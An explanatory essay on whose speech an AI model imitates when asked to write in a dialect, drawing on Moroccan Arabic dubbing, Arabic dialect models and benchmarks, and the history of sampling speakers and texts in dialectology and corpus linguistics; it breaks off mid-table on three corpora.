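# Who counts as the population when an AI imitates a group's speech

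## What it means for a machine to imitate a population's speech

Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people know them as chat assistants, which usually reply in the standard form of the user's language. They can also write in the manner of a particular group. Users ask for answers in their own dialect, companies want a help line that sounds local, and some researchers use a model in place of people they would otherwise interview. Each of these uses requires deciding which people make up the group. Developers often let the text they happen to have determine who is included.

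An AI asked to "answer in Moroccan Arabic" has no agreed standard to follow. Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, is the country's everyday spoken language. It differs a good deal from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of schools and official documents, and it has no official grammar or spelling. Studios that dub foreign television for Egyptians use the speech of Cairo by convention, but Moroccans have not agreed on a city whose speech should serve as the model. For *Dubbing in Moroccan Arabic, or when sound engineers become sociolinguists* (2024), Falchetta paid ten visits in 2023 to Plug-In, a Casablanca studio that dubs Turkish soap operas for the national channel 2M. He watched sound engineers and voice actors decide, line by line, what would count as Moroccan Arabic.

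The request leaves out much of what they argued over. The chief translator told Falchetta that job applicants with vocabulary from Fes are a problem. The head of the company had a line re-recorded because its verb for "lock" sounded rural to her, and she found that preposterous coming from a Turkish actress. A project manager sent back a line that used *bba* for "father" because the word suggests a working-class family, while *baba* suggests a wealthy one. Casablancans use the verb prefixes *ka-* and *ta-* more or less interchangeably, but one engineer hears *ta-* as talk among friends and *ka-* as polite, and a colleague of hers corrected a whole script from one to the other. A word for a morsel of food was cut for being "too dārīža". When Falchetta asked what variety was left after these changes, one answer was Casablanca speech, modified so that everyone could follow it.

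Linguists could not have given the studio a ready answer. Hachimi (2012), in *The urban and the urbane*, interviewed two women of Fes families living in Casablanca and found that the speech of the two cities has different associations with identity, lifestyle and even morality. *Better Sound Rural or Criminal?*, a study of the town of Temara, reports a division of Moroccan speech into old urban, rural and new urban varieties. Age probably matters as well. Falchetta notes that old cities such as Rabat had their own urban speech, which has receded over the past century as migrants arrived from the countryside. "The way people talk in Rabat" may therefore mean something different for a grandmother than for her grandson.

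### What a language model is a model of

Training works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program receives a stretch of existing text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to give the token the writer actually used a somewhat higher probability. For a text of tokens w₁, …, wₙ, training pushes up the sum of log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), across an enormous body of text. To write, the program draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Its output therefore follows the habits of whoever wrote the training text, though the procedure needs no record of who they were. Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2024) note in *Atlas-Chat*, their account of a model for Darija, that "How are you?" can appear as *kidayr* in Latin letters or in more than one Arabic spelling. Other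 things equal, the program will most often produce the form that the writers of the training text favoured.

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025), in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, draw the consequence. Any language model, they argue, models the variety of language that its training texts represent, "even if that variety of language is unknown". A variety in their sense is a population of texts, where "text" covers anything from a novel to a phone call, and facts about how people produced the texts mark it off from other varieties. They sort these facts along three dimensions:

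- Dialect is a matter of who produces the language: their region, class, ethnicity or other social background.
- Register is a matter of the situation, such as an interview, a tweet or a sermon, whoever is speaking.
- Period is the span of time in which people produced the texts.

Scottish novels by women of the twentieth century, one of their examples, are a variety defined by all three. Varieties also nest, from a whole language down to one person's speech, and a model may imitate a broader variety than its user had in mind. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, includes a sample chat in which a user asks for "How are you?" in different dialects. The model groups Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Libya under one heading, and only some of the phrases there are labelled with a country's name.

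A corpus here is a collection of texts or recordings that someone treats as a sample of a language variety. Its make-up determines which variety a model learns. Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, imagines a corpus of 60% Wikipedia articles, 20% news since 1987 and 20% social media posts. A developer might label the result a model of English, but a more exact label would be a model of mostly recent, mostly explanatory written English.

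Grieve and colleagues' claim that every language model represents some variety of language is hard to dispute, partly because it follows largely from their definitions. They hold that any sample of texts represents at least the smallest variety that contains it, so a few emails and conversations from Great Britain represent British English, just badly. No experiment could find a model without a variety. The narrower belief that a corpus matches the variety its builders meant to capture can be false, and Grieve and colleagues trace many failures of language models to this kind of mismatch. They also confine their argument to training on raw text, whether in the first pass or a later one on more specialised material. Chat assistants go through further stages, and Grieve and colleagues remark that ChatGPT's dialogue is less diverse and more artificial than everyday conversation. Their definitions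 also don't settle where one variety ends and the next begins. *Variation is the Norm* (2026), which takes up the same picture of language, points out that this depends on the criteria somebody chooses.

Grieve and colleagues count texts, while a request such as "answer in Moroccan Arabic" concerns people. The reference population is the speakers whose language a system should resemble. The source population is the people whose text or speech went into training. These populations can differ even if every text is genuine Moroccan Arabic, because someone who posts fifty times a day supplies far more of the training data than a neighbour who never posts, though both are equally Moroccan. The imitation target is the distribution of language that training, prompting or scoring steers the system to reproduce. Developers' decisions set this target even if they never write it down.

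### Five points at which people set the target

Those decisions are made at five stages: collecting text, filtering it, post-training, prompting and scoring. Different people are often in charge of each stage. Atlas-Chat is a good case to follow because Shang and colleagues document it closely.

Too little Darija text exists to train a large model from scratch, so Shang and colleagues started from Gemma 2, a family of models by Google, and inherited Google's choice of text. They then added about 458,000 example instructions with answers. Some of the translation examples come from MADAR, a set of matching sentences in the dialects of 25 Arab cities, from which the team used the Rabat sentences as "Darija". MADAR's sentences began as English travel phrases, which translators put into each dialect, so this choice determined the register as well as the city. Other examples came from tweets, YouTube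 comments, Facebook comments on the 2016 elections, news articles and a website of stories. Field linguists would recognise choosing among these sources as a problem of sampling speakers.

Filters then narrow the source population further. Native speakers on the project set a rule for choosing datasets. The rule allowed Darija mixed with Modern Standard Arabic but excluded Darija mixed with other dialects. This is a reasonable way to keep out Algerian or Egyptian text, but it may also exclude text by Moroccans near the Algerian border, if their ordinary speech shares features with their neighbours'. Of 12,813 tweets from an existing Moroccan collection, 6,362 remained after a review removed those in other dialects and those no longer online. The team found another 4,226 by searching for words that occur only in Darija. The list began with 31 words, but reviewers removed five that they recognised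 from other dialects. The search would miss Moroccans who tweet without using any of the remaining 26.

Post-training follows the initial training on raw text and uses example answers and human or automatic ratings to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Shang and colleagues added all their Darija at this stage, and ordinary Moroccans did not write all of it. About 161,000 of the examples, over a third, are English instructions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model by the American company Anthropic, translated into Darija. Shang and colleagues concede that a model trained mainly on English may miss nuances of Darija. They add that they did not tune their model on Darija speakers' preferences, so it lacked the ratings that shape many other assistants at this stage. Such choices can carry over to later models. The Jais Team, whose report appeared about two years later, list Atlas-Chat's data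 among the dialect resources in the line of work they build on.

The user also influences which variety a model imitates. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for Arabic dialects, reports that one of its researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic. It also reports that putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the dialect scores of Cohere's Command-R+ model on every kind of text tested. Whoever writes those examples is choosing a variety, perhaps without noticing.

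That leaves scoring, where somebody decides what counts as success. Robinson and colleagues compute the fidelity of a reply as a product of two numbers:

fidelity = (how dialectal the text is, from 0 to 1) × (probability that it belongs to the requested country)

The score multiplies the outputs of two trained classifiers, so a reply that one rates 0.8 for dialect and the other 0.5 for Morocco would get 0.4. The formula does not include town, class, age or setting, so a developer who optimised for it would be optimising for whatever the classifiers had learned to associate with Morocco as a whole. Even the country label is unreliable, because neighbouring dialects share many sentences. Robinson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 66% of one such classifier's apparent errors were not errors. They therefore use probabilities instead of a single label, and report a second score that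 accepts any dialect from the right region.

Their translation test is more specific, though not in a way a user would guess. It also draws on MADAR, but its Moroccan sentences come from Fes, the city whose vocabulary the Casablanca studio screens out. Since the test measures overlap with a reference translation, a correct Rabat translation can lose marks wherever Fes uses a different word. Atlas-Chat and AL-QASIDA both use the label "Moroccan", but they took their MADAR sentences from different cities.

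The definition of good dialect can change again when a later study reuses a test. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) reuses part of AL-QASIDA, whose test sentences come from wiki text, everyday phrases, tweets and song lyrics. It leaves out the tweets because the social media platform X forbids passing them on, so the platform's terms of use removed one register from the definition. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), the judge is a language model, GPT-5, with a language-identification program as a second check, so GPT-5's judgments of what is Moroccan become part of the standard.

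### Understanding a group, speaking to it, speaking as a member

Even a complete answer to "whose speech?" would not fix the target, because people want different things from a system that handles dialect.

Sometimes the aim is only for the machine to understand a population's speech. The reference population should then include everyone who may write in, including rural speakers and Fes families, and the machine can reply in any language they read, without imitating them. Robinson and colleagues tested nine models in 2024 and concluded that they understood Arabic dialects better than they produced them. Translation from a dialect into English scored higher than translation into the dialect, and most failed replies were in Modern Standard Arabic. Scores for translation into two different languages are not strictly comparable, so the human ratings are better evidence. Two Egyptian speakers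 and one Syrian judged the post-trained models' replies fluent and responsive to the request, but mostly in the wrong variety. Models have changed since then, but understanding a dialect and producing it are still different abilities, and a high score for understanding a group is no evidence that a system can talk like it.

Speaking to a group means addressing its members the way they want to be addressed, which may differ from how they talk. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several English dialects compared pairs of replies, 100 pairs per dialect. One reply in each pair was in the style of a user who speaks the dialect, and the other was in a style meant for an assistant. The speakers strongly preferred the assistant style for a model answering in their dialect. One annotator objected that the user-style reply "uses grammar that the model should not use", though annotators found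 the same features natural coming from a user.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, measure this aim by how far a model adapts to the person writing. They had native speakers with doctoral-level education put the same requests into several varieties of English, and choosing those speakers was itself a choice of reference population. They measure how much a model's replies to the dialect and standard versions differ in dialect features, then divide that by how much the requests themselves differ. A result of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the model answers everyone alike. The right amount of dialect therefore depends on the user, and a model can use too much. Kou and colleagues trained a small model four separate times on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and in about a third of the pairs the preferred answer was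 the dialect version. Depending on the run, the model's replies to users of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, then used the trained features at between 1.07 and 9.47 times the users' own rate. Kou and colleagues think a group's speakers should decide whether a model answers in their variety at all.

A user who asks a model to "write as a Glaswegian" wants it to speak as a member of the group, and this is the aim for which imitation in the strict sense matters. The model's output should be compared with what members say or write among themselves, in a stated setting and period. Kou and colleagues measure this separately, by comparing the model's rate of dialect features with the rate in authentic text. A model's default behaviour can differ greatly from what it is able to do. OLMo-2-7B, an open model, produced features of African American English (AAE) at 57% of the authentic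 rate when asked to use the user's variety, but at about 1% by default. Someone who audited only the defaults would have concluded that the model could not produce them. However, the 57% figure measures only how often certain grammatical features occur, and a reply can have the right number of them and still sound like a parody.

Two of these aims can conflict in a single piece of work. The chief translator at Plug-In wanted a scoundrel in a soap opera to call his mother *l-walida*, as a man of his background would. Her managers were thinking of the families watching, and they approved the word only after she fought for it.

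## How field linguists choose whose speech to record

Linguists have recorded dialects systematically since the nineteenth century, and they still disagree about whose speech to record. Nobody can interview a whole city, so a few people have to represent the rest. Dialect geographers picked the speakers least touched by outside influence. Later researchers drew names from lists of residents, and some sought out groups of friends. Each method suits a particular question about language, and much of the dispute is about using the recordings to answer a different question.

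### Older men in villages

In 1876 Georg Wenker began sending 40 test sentences to Germany's roughly 40,000 public schools, asking that a native speaker of the local dialect translate them. Two decades later Jules Gilliéron sent a fieldworker, Edmond Edmont, to 639 communities in France with a set questionnaire. Kurath (1972), in *Studies in Area Linguistics*, treats these two surveys as the start of large-scale sampling of living speech. In a later chapter, *The Social Dimension in Area Linguistics*, he notes that the European atlases in principle covered only "folk speech", and so left out the middle and upper classes.

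The best-known English example is the Survey of English Dialects, which Harold Orton and Eugen Dieth first discussed in the 1930s. After the war, their fieldworkers took a questionnaire of more than 1,300 questions to 313 places, most of them rural, and looked for lifelong residents. Dialect and Heritage's *The beginnings of an idea*, a history of the survey, describes the ideal informant as one of the "old men with good teeth", because missing teeth might distort the sounds. *Two Large-scale and Long-term Language Variation Surveys* (Upton and Llamas, 1999) reports that about 88% of the informants were men. Linguists now call such speakers NORMs, for non-mobile older rural males.

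Orton and Dieth wanted to know what had become of the sounds and words of Middle English, the language of Chaucer's time, so it made sense to look for speakers who had kept the oldest forms. The preference for men rested on a belief that women more readily adopt ways of speaking from outside their community. *Language Change* repeats this belief, citing some cultivated women in western New York State who in 1949 gave interviewers words and pronunciations from Eastern New England. That is weak evidence for a claim about women in general, and a survey that records few women can't test it. The belief still lasted. VARIENG, a research unit in Helsinki, describes a corpus of English rural speech, recorded mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, whose Devon part has no women as main speakers.

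Upton and Llamas think it unfair to blame Orton and Dieth for ignoring social differences they never set out to study. This seems right as a defence of the original survey, but Upton and Llamas also say that every England-wide map of regional variation in their own day depended on its data. Anyone who reads such a map as a picture of how England spoke in the 1950s is treating elderly villagers as representative of everyone else. The map also reflects those villagers' careful speech, which direct questions from a visiting scholar tend to draw out.

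### A random sample of the Lower East Side

Kurath's atlas of the eastern United States was broader than the European ones and included middle-class and "cultured" speakers. In New York, though, its fieldworker interviewed only 25 people in 1941, mainly people whose parents and grandparents were born in the city. In his 1964 thesis, *The Social Stratification of English in New York City* (published as a book in 1966), Labov objected that this left out the Jewish, Italian and black New Yorkers who made up most of the city's speakers. Allan Hubbell's independent study of 1950 had much the same gap, and 14 of his 30 informants were students at Columbia College. Hubbell wrote that whether New Yorkers pronounced or dropped the *r* in words like "car" was often "a matter of pure chance".

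Labov suspected that the pattern would appear only across many speakers and several styles of speech. He could not afford to draw a proper sample, so he used one from a 1961 survey of Manhattan's Lower East Side by Mobilization for Youth, a programme against juvenile delinquency. The programme's staff had listed 33,932 dwellings, drawn 1,250 households at random from evenly spaced stretches of the list, and picked one adult at random in each. Two years later, Labov and one assistant visited some of the people the survey had reached.

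| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Adults interviewed for the 1961 survey | 988 |
| After removing Puerto Ricans, a mainly Chinese group and some others | 617 |
| After taking only two thirds of the Jewish and Catholic working class | 553 |
| Native speakers of English, by Labov's rule | 312 |
| Still in the area and able to take part | 195 |
| Completed the full interview | 122 |
| New Yorkers in the main analysis | 81 |

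The exclusions shaped the result as much as the random draw did. Labov left out all 280 Puerto Ricans because very few of the adults had grown up in the country with English as their native language. Fewer than half of the lowest class group met his rule for native speakers, compared with more than two thirds of the highest. He estimated that the people who remained eligible represented about 23,000 of the area's roughly 100,000 residents.

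Labov also relied partly on judgment in the last step. He dropped four people whose speech did not fit his idea of a New Yorker, and removed two black working-class New Yorkers at random to even out the proportions. He then added three people to fill out the top class, two of them on the advice of a local politician. Kurath gives different figures for the middle stages, though he agrees on 988, 195, 122 and 81.

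Labov made an unusual effort to study the speech of people who had refused to be interviewed. He or his assistant approached them again, often by telephone, and asked questions about their television reception that led them to say "four", "thirteen", "bad" and "off", which contain the sounds he was studying. He got 33 interviews this way from people who had refused or whom he had not reached, and their speech showed the same class differences as the main sample.

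Labov recorded people talking casually, talking carefully, reading a text aloud and reading lists of words. They pronounced the *r* more often the higher their class and the more careful their speech, a pattern the older surveys had missed. Much of the variation Hubbell had taken for chance followed this pattern. A survey of old families and college students could hardly have shown the pattern, because such a survey left out most of the working class and lower middle class.

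Kurath admired the method but doubted that the Lower East Side could represent New York. He argued that other parts of Manhattan had a very different social structure, and that somebody would have to study Harlem and Washington Heights before making claims about the city. Labov in effect replied that the area contained all the city's main ethnic groups, and that a pattern that appeared despite such a mixture should be easier to find elsewhere. That is a reasonable guess, but selecting people at random within one district does not support it. *Employing geographical principles for sampling in state of the art dialectological projects* reports a similar complaint by the linguist David Britain, that research in this tradition has at worst largely ignored space.

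### Lists, quotas and introductions

A random sample needs a sampling frame, which is a list or procedure for selecting people. For his study of Norwich in the late 1960s, Peter Trudgill drew 50 adults from the electoral register and added ten schoolchildren, who were not on it. This method has an advantage over the village surveys because the researcher's idea of a good dialect speaker does not affect who is drawn. However, people missing from the list cannot be selected, and those on it can refuse to take part.

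With a quota sample, the researcher decides in advance how many people of each kind to record, then looks for them. For their 1971 study of Montreal French, David and Gillian Sankoff chose 120 speakers to cover both sexes and a range of ages and social backgrounds. A small random draw may turn up only two elderly working-class women, too few to compare with other groups. Quotas prevent this, but they make the sample depend more on the interviewer's judgement and on who is willing to take part.

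Lesley and James Milroy used a third method in Belfast in the 1970s. Lesley Milroy approached people as a friend of a friend and recorded 46 speakers in three working-class neighbourhoods. She scored each from 0 to 5 on local ties, such as having relatives nearby or working with neighbours. People with stronger ties tended to use more of the local forms, though the pattern differed between neighbourhoods and between men and women. Such introductions produce relaxed conversation that a stranger with a list would struggle to get. They also make it impossible to say what share of Belfast uses the local forms, since people with few friends are less likely to enter the sample.

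All these samples are much smaller than an opinion poll's. Labov justified this by saying that people control their pronunciation much less than their answers to a pollster. He found that 10 to 20 instances of a sound gave a stable figure for one speaker, and 10 to 20 speakers gave a stable figure for a social class, while the figures for groups of four or five fluctuated. Gillian Sankoff later suggested that recording more than about 150 speakers adds little, even in a complicated community. These rules of thumb come from common sounds, and a rare word or construction would need much more speech. In a later edition of his book, Labov surveyed 37 studies of large cities from 1966 to 2006 and credited some with better stratified samples than his own.

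### What holds a speech community together

Linguists usually call the population they sample a speech community. Labov defined New York's by shared norms. People who grew up in the city differ in how often they pronounce an *r*, but nearly all of them shift in the same direction when they speak carefully. When he played them recorded sentences, they also judged the pronunciations similarly, while people raised in other regions gave a wide range of answers. A docker and a lawyer can therefore belong to one community without sounding alike, if they agree on which pronunciation is better.

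John Gumperz, a linguistic anthropologist, put more weight on contact. In a 1968 essay, he described a speech community as people who interact regularly and frequently through a shared set of signs, and whose use of language distinguishes them from other groups. His fieldwork shows that contact does not make people talk alike. He studied ten features of pronunciation in an Indian village with 31 castes and found that these features divided the castes into six groups.

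These definitions include different people. Of the 553 Lower East Siders whose records Labov examined, 241 failed his test for native speakers. Many of them had presumably dealt with English-speaking neighbours and shopkeepers for decades, so Gumperz's definition could include them. Labov excluded non-native speakers before he measured how far New Yorkers agree, so the agreement he found is among people who grew up there.

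This gives some support to the more sceptical view that the speech community is a category the analyst imposes. Labov wrote that the New York community has no fixed boundaries and that "many doubtful cases" blur the line between native speaker and foreigner. But an analyst's boundary can still be good or bad, and the evidence supports Labov's, because his New Yorkers disagreed with each other less than the outsiders did.

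Linguists can also ask speakers to draw the boundary themselves. Willem Grootaers asked people in a number of Japanese villages whether people in neighbouring villages spoke differently, and reported in 1959 that their answers were of little use in finding dialect boundaries. Labov thought Grootaers had given up too soon, because what people believe about their neighbours' speech is worth studying for its own sake.

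### Labov's case against the isolated speaker

By the early 1970s Labov had lost some faith in one-on-one interviews. In *The linguistic consequences of being a lame* (1973), he argued that some members of a community are poor evidence for its vernacular, meaning the everyday speech people use when they pay least attention to how they talk. "Lame" was Harlem slang for someone outside the groups that hung out on the street. Labov claimed that boys who were lames had a measurably different grammar from the groups' members, and that researchers kept recording lames by mistake.

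In Labov's view, a vernacular belongs to a group. Friends who talk all day correct each other mercilessly. He cites a gang that others called the Cream Puffs for years because someone had heard one member say "Aw shucks!" A boy who spends his time at home or with teachers escapes this pressure and hears more standard English. Labov expected the most consistent vernacular from speakers between about 9 and 18, before work and adult life pull them towards the standard.

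To test this, Labov needed to know which boys belonged to a group. With the boys' help, his team listed all 94 boys aged 6 to 19 in a thirteen-storey building on Fifth Avenue in Harlem. They asked boys whom they hung out with and plotted who named whom. Seventeen boys formed a group called the Thunderbirds, and Labov compared its members with four boys from the building who belonged to no group. All of them seemed at first hearing to speak the same kind of AAE, and the differences appeared only when the team counted features of their speech.

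| Feature | Thunderbirds | Four non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting *is* | 52% | 12% |
| *It* for *there*, as in "It's a policeman at the door" | 79% | 9% |
| "Nobody knows nothing" in place of "anything" | 98% | 76% |
| "I asked him could he do it" in place of "if he could" | 80% | 20% |

Speakers can say *is* in full, contract it to *'s*, or leave it out. Labov treats omission as a further step after contraction, so he calculates the omission rate by dividing omissions by the total of omissions and contractions. The Thunderbirds had 110 omissions and 100 contractions, a rate of 110 / (110 + 100), or 0.52. The two sets of boys contracted *is* about equally often, which makes the gap in omission more meaningful.

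The same measure worked inside a larger club, the Jets. Its two sets of core members omitted *is* at rates of 0.70 and 0.63, and lower-status members at 0.61 and 0.56. Boys on the club's edges had a rate of 0.33, close to the 0.36 of local boys who did not belong. This suggests that a boy's grammar depends on how closely his friendships tie him to the group, even among boys who live within a few blocks of each other.

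Labov's warning about method follows from how researchers find speakers. Teachers, parents and youth leaders tend to introduce them to boys who get on with adults. These boys are disproportionately the isolated ones, whose speech usually leans towards the standard. An informant may also err in the opposite direction, producing a stereotype of his own dialect because he realises that the linguist wants whatever is least standard. Labov thought this had happened to Marvin Loflin, whose grammar of AAE rested on about a year's work with one 14-year-old boy.

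Labov then applied the argument to his colleagues. Most linguists, he wrote, had drifted away from their local peer groups by early adolescence, and further study of language had blurred whatever vernacular they had. He included himself, as a former outsider in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Yet many linguists of the time, following Noam Chomsky, built grammars on their own sense of which sentences were possible. When two disagreed about a sentence, they often said they spoke different dialects. Labov regarded these "dialects" as products of the linguists' theories. He thought Black graduate students had also lost some of their vernacular, but that they were much closer to it than any white student and could learn to judge their distance from it.

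Critics have replied that this argument relies on an unstated idea of authenticity. Mary Bucholtz, in *Sociolinguistic nostalgia and the authentication of identity* (2003), argued that sociolinguists had kept the dialectologists' romantic picture of the real speaker as someone sheltered from outside influence, and had made themselves the judges of who qualifies. Linguists sought out both the elderly Yorkshire farmer and the fifteen-year-old Jet because standard English had reached them least.

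Labov's paper contains evidence for both sides. He identified members by their friendships and shared activities, which did not guarantee a link with grammar, so the link he found is a real finding. The steady decline in vernacular grammar from the centre of the Jets to the edge also seems to reflect more than a romantic view of the core members. Four non-members are too few by the standard of his own thesis, but his comparisons with eight and ten non-members point in the same direction.

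Vaughn is a more awkward case for Labov. He was a core member of the Jets and one of their six best fighters, but he had moved to the area only the year before and did not talk like the others. In phrases like "just me", he dropped the *t* in 4 of 17 cases, while other Jets dropped it nearly every time. Labov wrote that excluding Vaughn from the group's averages would be justified. His late arrival is an independent reason to exclude him, but nobody would have looked for a reason if he had sounded like the rest. Excluding members because they speak differently makes a group's speech look more uniform than it is.

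The argument is weakest where it treats consistent speech as typical speech. The Thunderbirds were 17 of the 38 boys aged 9 to 13 in their building, so most boys of that age there were outside the group. Labov's comparisons include no girls. The working-class adults he had interviewed omitted *is* at a rate of only 0.21, lower than even the isolated boys. He sensibly held back from calling the adults lame, because his team had not recorded them among their friends. Still, in his evidence, the speakers of the purest vernacular were a minority of adolescent boys. The anthropologist Marcyliena Morgan objected in the 1990s that research on AAE had treated such young men as the authentic speakers and neglected everyone else, especially women.

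Labov recorded peer groups in Harlem, but he called random sampling essential for describing a community as a whole, and his project also used a stratified random sample of 100 adults. The Jets are a good choice for a linguist who wants the grammar at its most regular, but describing how people in Harlem talk would also require recording the boys who stayed home, their sisters and their parents.

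### The trouble with native speakers

Nearly all of these studies include only native speakers, and Labov's thesis shows how hard that term is to define in practice. He classified people by birthplace and age of arrival, not by first language. People born abroad counted as native speakers if they had come before the age of eight and had no marked foreign accent. Many of his informants had first spoken Yiddish, Italian, Ukrainian or Polish, and most of them had switched to English by the time they learned to read.

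Labov later moved the age limit to arrival before five because of two women, aged 49 and 69, who had come from Hungary and Czechoslovakia at five. Neither had a pronounced accent, but in chart after chart their figures differed from those of other New Yorkers of their age and background. The new limit excluded them, although the older woman had by then lived in the United States for more than sixty years. If a researcher adjusts the definition to remove speakers who sound different, the finding that native speakers resemble one another becomes partly circular.

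Other critics attacked the category of native speaker itself. Thomas Paikeday, a lexicographer, argued in *The Native Speaker Is Dead!* (1985) that linguists use the term for an ideal judge of grammar who doesn't exist, and that proficient users of a language would serve just as well. In 1990, Ben Rampton proposed separating expertise in a language, inheritance of it from one's family, and loyalty to it, since a person can have any of these without the others. A woman who grew up hearing Punjabi at home but can barely hold a conversation in it has inheritance without much expertise. She may or may not answer a researcher's advertisement for "native speakers" of Punjabi, depending on how she understands the phrase.

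The defence of the term "native speaker" is mostly practical. Alan Davies, who wrote a book on the question, accepted that the native speaker is partly a myth but thought that language teaching and testing still need one as a model. Fieldworkers use the label as shorthand for a check on where and when people learned to speak, and skipping it can spoil a study. In 1955 Putnam and O'Hern published an account of what they took to be the dialect of one black neighbourhood in Washington. Labov found that, of the 39 speakers whose birthplace was known, three were born in the neighbourhood, 15 elsewhere in Washington and 21 in southern states.

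## How corpus builders define a population of texts

Field linguists choose people and record what they say. In the early 1960s, other researchers began to choose texts instead. They wanted collections they could search by computer to count how often words and constructions occur, and printed text was much cheaper to collect than speech. Their field became known as corpus linguistics.

Sampling texts instead of speakers changes who counts. A novelist and a bus driver count once each in a sample of speakers, but in a sample of published texts the novelist may appear three times and the bus driver never. But a collection of texts can include sermons, court hearings and instruction manuals, which a linguist who interviews people at home would rarely record. Builders of language models also collect texts, so their position is closer to the corpus linguist's than to the fieldworker's.

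### Biber's procedure

Many arguments about corpus design go back to the linguist Douglas Biber. *Representativeness in corpus design* (Biber 1993) describes a procedure for making a corpus represent a language. The first step is to define the population by deciding which texts belong to it and what kinds of text it contains. A corpus builder who chooses "American English" must still decide whether shopping lists or court transcripts belong. Biber classified texts by their circumstances, such as whether they are spoken or written, published or private, and meant for one person or for a crowd.

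Builders then need a sampling frame, which is a list from which to draw texts. Nobody has a list of all American texts, so they use an existing list, such as a library catalogue. Next they stratify, which means dividing the population into kinds of text and drawing at random within each kind, so that even a small corpus includes less common kinds, such as sermons.

How many texts are enough depends on how much the texts differ. Biber suggested measuring this in a pilot corpus and applying a standard formula from statistics:

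number of texts = (1.96 × s / e)²

Here s is the standard deviation of a feature's rate, which measures how much the rate varies from text to text, and e is the error the builder will tolerate at 95% confidence. In 481 texts that Biber had already analysed, nouns occurred an average of 180.5 times per 1,000 words, with s = 35.6. Estimating that rate to within 5% takes about 60 texts. Conditional clauses averaged 2.5 per 1,000 words, with s = 2.2, and estimating their rate to within 5% takes about 1,190 texts. A corpus can therefore be large enough for one feature and far too small for another. The formula also assumes random sampling, so it does not correct for a sampling frame that leaves out part of the population.

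After collecting some texts, the builder measures again, revises the design and collects more. This process can become circular if builders start choosing texts for their linguistic features, because the corpus then can't show how common those features are. For example, the tweets that Atlas-Chat's developers found by searching for Darija-only words may be good training material, but they will overstate how often Moroccans use those words. *Representativeness, balance and sampling*, a textbook unit that follows the linguist John Sinclair on this point, says builders should at first choose texts by external criteria, such as who wrote them and where they appeared.

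### Balance and proportion

The builder still has to decide how much of each kind of text to include. Opinion pollsters usually aim for proportion, so if a tenth of a country's adults are over 75, about a tenth of the sample should be too. Biber thought this was the wrong aim for most corpora. He estimated that a proportional sample of the language people produce would be roughly 90% conversation and 3% letters and notes. Newspapers, fiction, academic prose, lectures, broadcasts and everything else would share the remaining 7%.

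Part of his objection was practical, since nobody knows the proportions of different kinds of text. He also thought that linguists would learn little they wanted to know from such a corpus. They don't need a corpus to learn that conversations resemble each other, and most of the registers they want to compare fall in the small remainder. He also argued that books, newspapers and news broadcasts have much more influence than their share of all language suggests. He concluded that a corpus should cover the full range of variation in a language, whatever the proportions. Corpus linguists often call a corpus like this balanced, though Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022), in *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*, complain that linguists have defined "balance" in contradictory ways.

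In *Corpus Linguistics*, the Hungarian linguist Tamás Váradi agreed that proportions are hard to establish. His example was the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose printed in 1961, in which 9 of the 500 samples are humour. To show that this is proportional, someone would have to find that humour made up 1.8% of everything Americans wrote that year, which would itself require a representative sample. But he objected to Biber's solution because it gave no way to measure a register's influence. The builder therefore has to judge what is important, and careful random selection within each category cannot make up for that. Váradi also thought it reflected poorly on the field to keep the word "representative" while changing its meaning.

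Váradi seems right about the word, but Biber's approach does linguists little harm. Suppose contractions such as "don't" occur 40 times per 1,000 words in conversation and twice in academic prose. A corpus with equal amounts of both gives an overall rate of 21, and a corpus with nine parts conversation to one part academic prose gives 36.2. A linguist can report the two rates separately and reweight them later if someone works out the true proportions. This defence is weaker for language models, because training mixes the texts. A model can learn that the two settings differ, but when a request doesn't specify the setting, the proportions in the mixture will influence the model's output.

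### Counting writers or counting readers

Anyone who wants proportions must decide whether to count the language people produce or the language they receive. Imagine a city of 500,000 adults with one newspaper. Each adult speaks 10,000 words a day, usually to one listener. The newspaper prints 50,000 words a day, and 200,000 readers each read 3,000 of them.

| | Words produced per day | Words received per day |
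|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Newspaper | 50,000 | 600 million |
| Newspaper's share of the total | 0.001% | about 11% |

The newspaper has few writers and many readers, so its weight is about 10,000 times greater if the builder counts what people receive.

The builders of the British National Corpus (BNC), about 100 million words finished in 1994, tried to take account of both. The *BNC User Reference Guide* notes that few people write for publication, but that published text is a much better sample of what people read. Published text therefore makes up most of the written part. The builders did not select by readership alone, because a few bestsellers and popular magazines would have crowded out everything else. They limited books chosen from bestseller lists to 120,000 words per author. They also aimed for 25% imaginative writing, more than its share of published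 output, because of literature's cultural role. This target applies Biber's argument from influence, and the exact figure is as hard to justify as Váradi would expect. Speech makes up about 10% of the corpus. The builders agreed that an ideal corpus would have much more, but they could not afford to record and transcribe it.

Geoffrey Leech, a British linguist who worked on the BNC, later suggested a more systematic way to count reception. *New resources, or just better old ones?* (Leech 2007) proposed counting each time someone reads or hears a text as one unit, so a radio programme with a million listeners would count a million times. This would make the rule explicit, but it would also give bestsellers heavy weight again.

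If a system is supposed to talk like the members of a group, the natural thing to count is what they say and write, because people who watch the news every night don't start to speak like newsreaders. What members are used to reading and hearing also matters if the system only addresses the group.

### Where three corpora drew their boundaries

The builders of the Brown Corpus, the conversational part of the BNC and the International Corpus of English (ICE) each defined their population differently.

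| | Brown | BNC conversations | ICE, for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,014,312 words | about 4.2 million words | about 1 million words |
| Period | 1961 | early 1990s | 1990 or later |
| Kinds of text | printed prose | everyday conversation | 300 spoken and 200 written texts |
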